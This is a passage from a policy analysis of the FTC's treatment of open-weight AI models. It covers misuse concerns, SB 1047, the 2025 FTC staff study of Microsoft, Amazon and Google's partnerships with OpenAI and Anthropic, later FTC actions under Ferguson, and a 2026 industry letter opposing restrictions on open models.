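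The image example shows a problem specific to open models, since anyone with the weights can try to undo the safeguards. Khan's remark about voice cloning is weaker evidence, because criminals can also clone voices with closed services, and she gave no figures on which they use. Still, a closed developer can block an abusive customer, while the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Startups can therefore keep using their copies if the developer stops releasing the model openly, but so can criminals.

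Developers can make misuse harder before they release a model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it expected people to run the model without the other protections in its own products. Meta also advises companies to add their own safeguards, but this only helps with companies that want them.

A week after Khan's speech, Jung addressed the misuse question in his comments for TechFreedom on the FTC staff's July post. He thought the staff were right to "publicly celebrate, rather than stigmatize" open-weight models. He preferred the FTC's existing consumer protection powers, which come with established checks, to SB 1047, the AI safety bill then before California's legislature. He said the bill would create a state agency to license open-weight models and would severely punish even well-meaning entrepreneurs whose models others misused, and he feared this would discourage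 development.

Jung overstated the role of licensing in the bill. Developers would have had to certify their own compliance to a new state office, but they would not have needed a licence to release a model. He was also comparing remedies for different problems. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. It would have done little about voice cloning, because the models used for that cost much less to train. The FTC's consumer protection powers suit fraud better, but the agency normally uses them after someone has broken the law, which is a poor way to deal with a catastrophe. Even against fraud, they work only if the agency can find the people responsible.

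Khan did not mention SB 1047 in her speech or take a position on it. She asked the founders to be "clear-eyed about the risks" of openness, but proposed no limits on releasing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

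## What did the FTC's study of AI partnerships find, and what has the agency done since?

In January 2025, FTC staff reported that three large cloud providers that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic had gained guaranteed cloud customers, access to the developers' technology and, in some cases, exclusive rights, as well as shares. Staff barely mentioned open weights and did not analyse whether the partnerships harmed competition. But their evidence on scarce chips matters for open models, because a startup that downloads a free model usually has to rent machines to run it. The FTC does not appear to have published a view on open weights since Andrew Ferguson became chair in January 2025, and most of its known AI work since then has been on consumer protection.

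### How staff carried out the study

The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff chose these three because press reports suggested they were the largest of their kind. They asked the five companies for their agreements, the reasons for them, and evidence of how much influence each partner had over the other. They also asked for senior managers' analyses of the effects on competition, documents about the supply of chips and other inputs, and anything the companies had given to other governments looking into the same deals.

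The companies' evidence ran to September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. Staff did not send orders to rival AI developers, smaller cloud providers or customers. They blacked out many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" cloud provider did something but not which one.

### What the partners agreed

The amounts below come from press reports and company statements that staff compiled.

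| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Staff called this arrangement "circular spending". Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon, for example, reportedly required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. In effect, the investor provides much of its investment as computing, which lowers its risk. One cloud provider wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

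The cloud providers also stood to gain if the developers did well. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and OpenAI had reportedly capped Microsoft's share of its profits at $92 billion. Press reports described agreements giving the cloud providers part of the developers' revenue, including revenue from the developers' own APIs.

Some terms limited where and how the developers could sell or run their models. OpenAI had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers. These restrictions remove one of the main ways a developer could compete with its investor for customers.

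The partners also exchanged a lot of information. At least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. In return, the developers got discounted computing, technical help and access to the cloud providers' business customers. One company told its managers that only a few developers could keep scaling up their models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough computing power to stay ahead.

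### The three areas to watch

Staff thought the partnerships might affect access to computing power and talent. A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer might limit the computing power it sells to that developer's rivals. Chips were already scarce in 2023, when some developers reported waiting months to rent them. One cloud provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share and that this encouraged "hoarding behavior". On talent, staff pointed to deals in which a large company hired a startup's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the startup. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in such a deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company.

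The second concern was switching costs. A spending commitment gives a developer a reason to stay with its investor, and moving is also technically difficult. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips would have to change its software to switch clouds. It might also have to pay egress fees, which cloud providers charge for moving data out.

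Staff also worried that the three cloud providers, which all build models that compete with their partners' models, could use sensitive information about a partner's methods, customers and finances to improve their own products. In one internal document, a company described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

Staff presented these as possibilities for the FTC to examine further and did not say that any had harmed competition. By the time the report came out, Britain's competition authority had opened and closed investigations into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

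### What the study means for open-weight models

Staff discussed open weights only in the background passage described earlier, not in the areas to watch, and did not connect their findings on compute to companies that use open models. The findings are still relevant to those companies. A startup that has downloaded a model's weights no longer depends on the model's owner, but unless it buys its own machines, it depends on whoever rents them out. A steep rise in the rent can cancel the benefit of switching, as in the earlier worked example.

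The most relevant evidence is a 2023 internal document in which one of the three cloud providers wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups". These startups needed chips for short periods to train or fine-tune models and could not commit to long contracts. Khan expected open weights to help companies like these, but a free base model is of limited use to a startup that cannot get the chips to fine-tune it.

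That document describes one provider's shortage in 2023, and staff said it was unclear whether the provider's ability to serve startups had changed since. The shortage may be less of a problem for startups that use an open model unmodified, because many companies host the popular ones. The developers who complained about compute in the SlashData and Mozilla survey cited its cost, not an inability to rent chips.

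Cloud providers can also learn from the open models they host. All three companies in the study run services that let customers choose among many models, including the provider's own. Microsoft listed nearly 1,700 models in 2024. Providers can see which models customers use and how much. At least one used such data to compare its own models with other companies' and make business decisions. A provider could notice that an open model was popular for a particular task and build a competing model.

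A developer that releases its model's weights cannot see how people use the downloaded copies, so cloud providers may have better information about demand than the developer does. A startup can reveal less to them by running the model on rented machines it manages itself or on its own hardware.

It is less clear whether the cloud providers would favour closed models. FTC staff asked in a post published with the report how cloud providers might steer customers towards their own models, but left the question for future work. A provider that receives part of a closed developer's revenue has a reason to promote that developer's models. But it also earns money when customers rent machines to run open models, and may lose those customers to another cloud if it makes open models hard to find.

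### The partial dissents

Ferguson and Holyoak both supported publishing the report. Ferguson wrote that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to understand the partnerships, and that company documents had added to what was already known. Holyoak (2025) agreed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the report improved understanding of an important part of the economy. They objected to the chapter on areas to watch.

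Ferguson called that chapter speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and he thought these limits "should foreclose the drawing of broad conclusions" about AI or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

Staff had already accepted much of this criticism, writing in the same chapter that analysing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope and would require evidence from companies outside the study. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether the FTC should publish questions it had not tried to answer.

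Ferguson advised readers to skip the chapter, and he was right that it cannot show harm to competition. But it contains some of the report's best evidence, including the cloud providers' own statements about hoarding and about startups they could not serve.

Neither dissent mentions open weights or rejects the concern about large technology companies. Ferguson wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to these companies' dominance, and that the FTC must stop them from protecting themselves by controlling AI developers. He also warned that rushing to regulate AI could destroy the industry or drive it abroad. Holyoak wanted future work to examine whether agreements between AI companies might contain terms that restrict free speech.

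### The FTC under Ferguson

Ferguson was still chair in September 2026. President Trump fired the Commission's two Democratic members in 2025. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Trump has since nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, to be its third Republican commissioner. The Senate held a hearing on the nomination on 1 December.

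The agency is also under closer presidential control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court rejected the legal limits on a president's power to remove commissioners. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that, days after the ruling, the FTC released an AI policy statement that closely followed the White House's AI agenda. A future FTC position on open weights will therefore likely depend heavily on what the White House wants.

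Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. They wanted the exemptions so they could agree on limits to AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. An agreement to slow down would reduce competition among the companies that signed it, although open-model developers outside it might use the time to catch up.

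Another Republican commissioner, Mark Meador, wants the agency to use its competition powers more ambitiously. In a speech on 14 September, he accused Khan of putting her own ambitions ahead of the FTC's mission. But he also argued for using Section 5 against difficult new practices and for more market studies, as Keith (2026) reports in *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*. He complained that FTC leaders had preferred cases with "comparatively clear paths to victory". A case against a company that opened a model to win users and then closed it would be the kind of difficult case he wants the agency to take on. However, Meador was speaking generally, and one commissioner's speech does not commit the agency.

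The FTC does not appear to have brought a competition case over the AI partnerships. Bloomberg reported in November 2024, while Khan was still chair, that the agency had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that included its cloud and AI businesses. It is unclear how far that investigation has progressed.

Some of Microsoft's customers still want regulators to act. Woollacott (2026), in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*, describes a survey in which US technology leaders said they chose Azure mainly to avoid fees. Such fees could make it expensive for a company running an open model to move to a cheaper cloud. But a survey cannot show whether Microsoft's terms are illegal, and these customers complained about its software licensing in general rather than about AI models.

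### Consumer protection work on AI

The FTC's best-known AI investigation is about consumer protection, though it involves both developers from the partnership study. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over the possible dangers of their technology. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) also describes it as an inquiry into consumer risks. The investigation is separate from the 2025 study of the developers' deals with cloud providers and is not evidence that the FTC is pursuing the competition concerns that study raised.

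The AI policy statement is also about consumer protection. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed using its powers against unfair or deceptive practices when an AI company secretly steers its system's answers, for example to promote an ideology, instead of giving users what they asked for or would reasonably expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that Trump had ordered the agency to say how these powers might override state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The proposal is closer to Holyoak's concern about speech than to Khan's concern about dependence on a few suppliers. Before the proposal, the agency's AI initiatives under Ferguson mostly dealt with allegedly deceptive claims about what AI products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

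### How the partnerships have changed

The developers now have more cloud suppliers than they did when FTC staff studied them. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. It gave up that right when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The following month, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic, which already used Amazon's and Google's clouds, committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

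These deals weaken the concern that a single cloud provider could lock in a developer. They do less to help startups get chips, because the same three companies are still major suppliers and have now promised much more of their capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic. Startups' access to chips depends on how quickly the cloud providers and their smaller competitors can add capacity.

### The White House's AI Action Plan

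In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which supports open models for some of the same reasons as Khan. It argues that startups can use them without depending on a closed developer, and that businesses and governments can use them without sending sensitive data to one. The plan lets developers decide whether to release weights, but recommends that the government create a supportive environment for open models. It also aims to make American open models a global standard, which was not part of the FTC's argument.

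The plan also says that large cloud providers often require long contracts that many startups cannot afford, which matches the internal document in the FTC study. It proposes a better financial market for computing, similar to the markets where companies buy commodities for immediate or future delivery. Startups could then buy computing for short periods without a long commitment. This might help if existing capacity is badly allocated, but a market cannot by itself fix a shortage of chips.

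The plan directs the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration so that they do not unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the agency cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 consumer protection order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Ferguson and Holyoak had opposed the Rytr case from the start. The Microsoft investigation also began while Khan was chair, so the same instruction could affect it.

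### The 2026 industry letter

By July 2026 the industry feared that the government might restrict open models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting them amid concern about Chinese AI. In a letter on 24 July, Microsoft and other companies argued against prohibition. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reported the letter that day as a plea to policymakers. Restrictions on Chinese models would remove many of the strongest open models now available to US startups.

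The signatories' argument about lock-in resembles Khan's. They wrote that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. They also asked policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid broad restrictions on distillation.

The letter initially had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and later had more than 200. OpenAI and Google joined within days, after their absence attracted attention. Amazon has also signed, so the signatories include four of the five companies in the FTC's study. Anthropic has not signed, and Masnick notes that it has never released an open-weight model.

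The letter's proposals on compute would probably bring more business to Amazon, Google and Microsoft if governments paid for startups to use commercial clouds. The signatories did not ask the FTC to examine the cloud providers' partnerships or their control over scarce chips.
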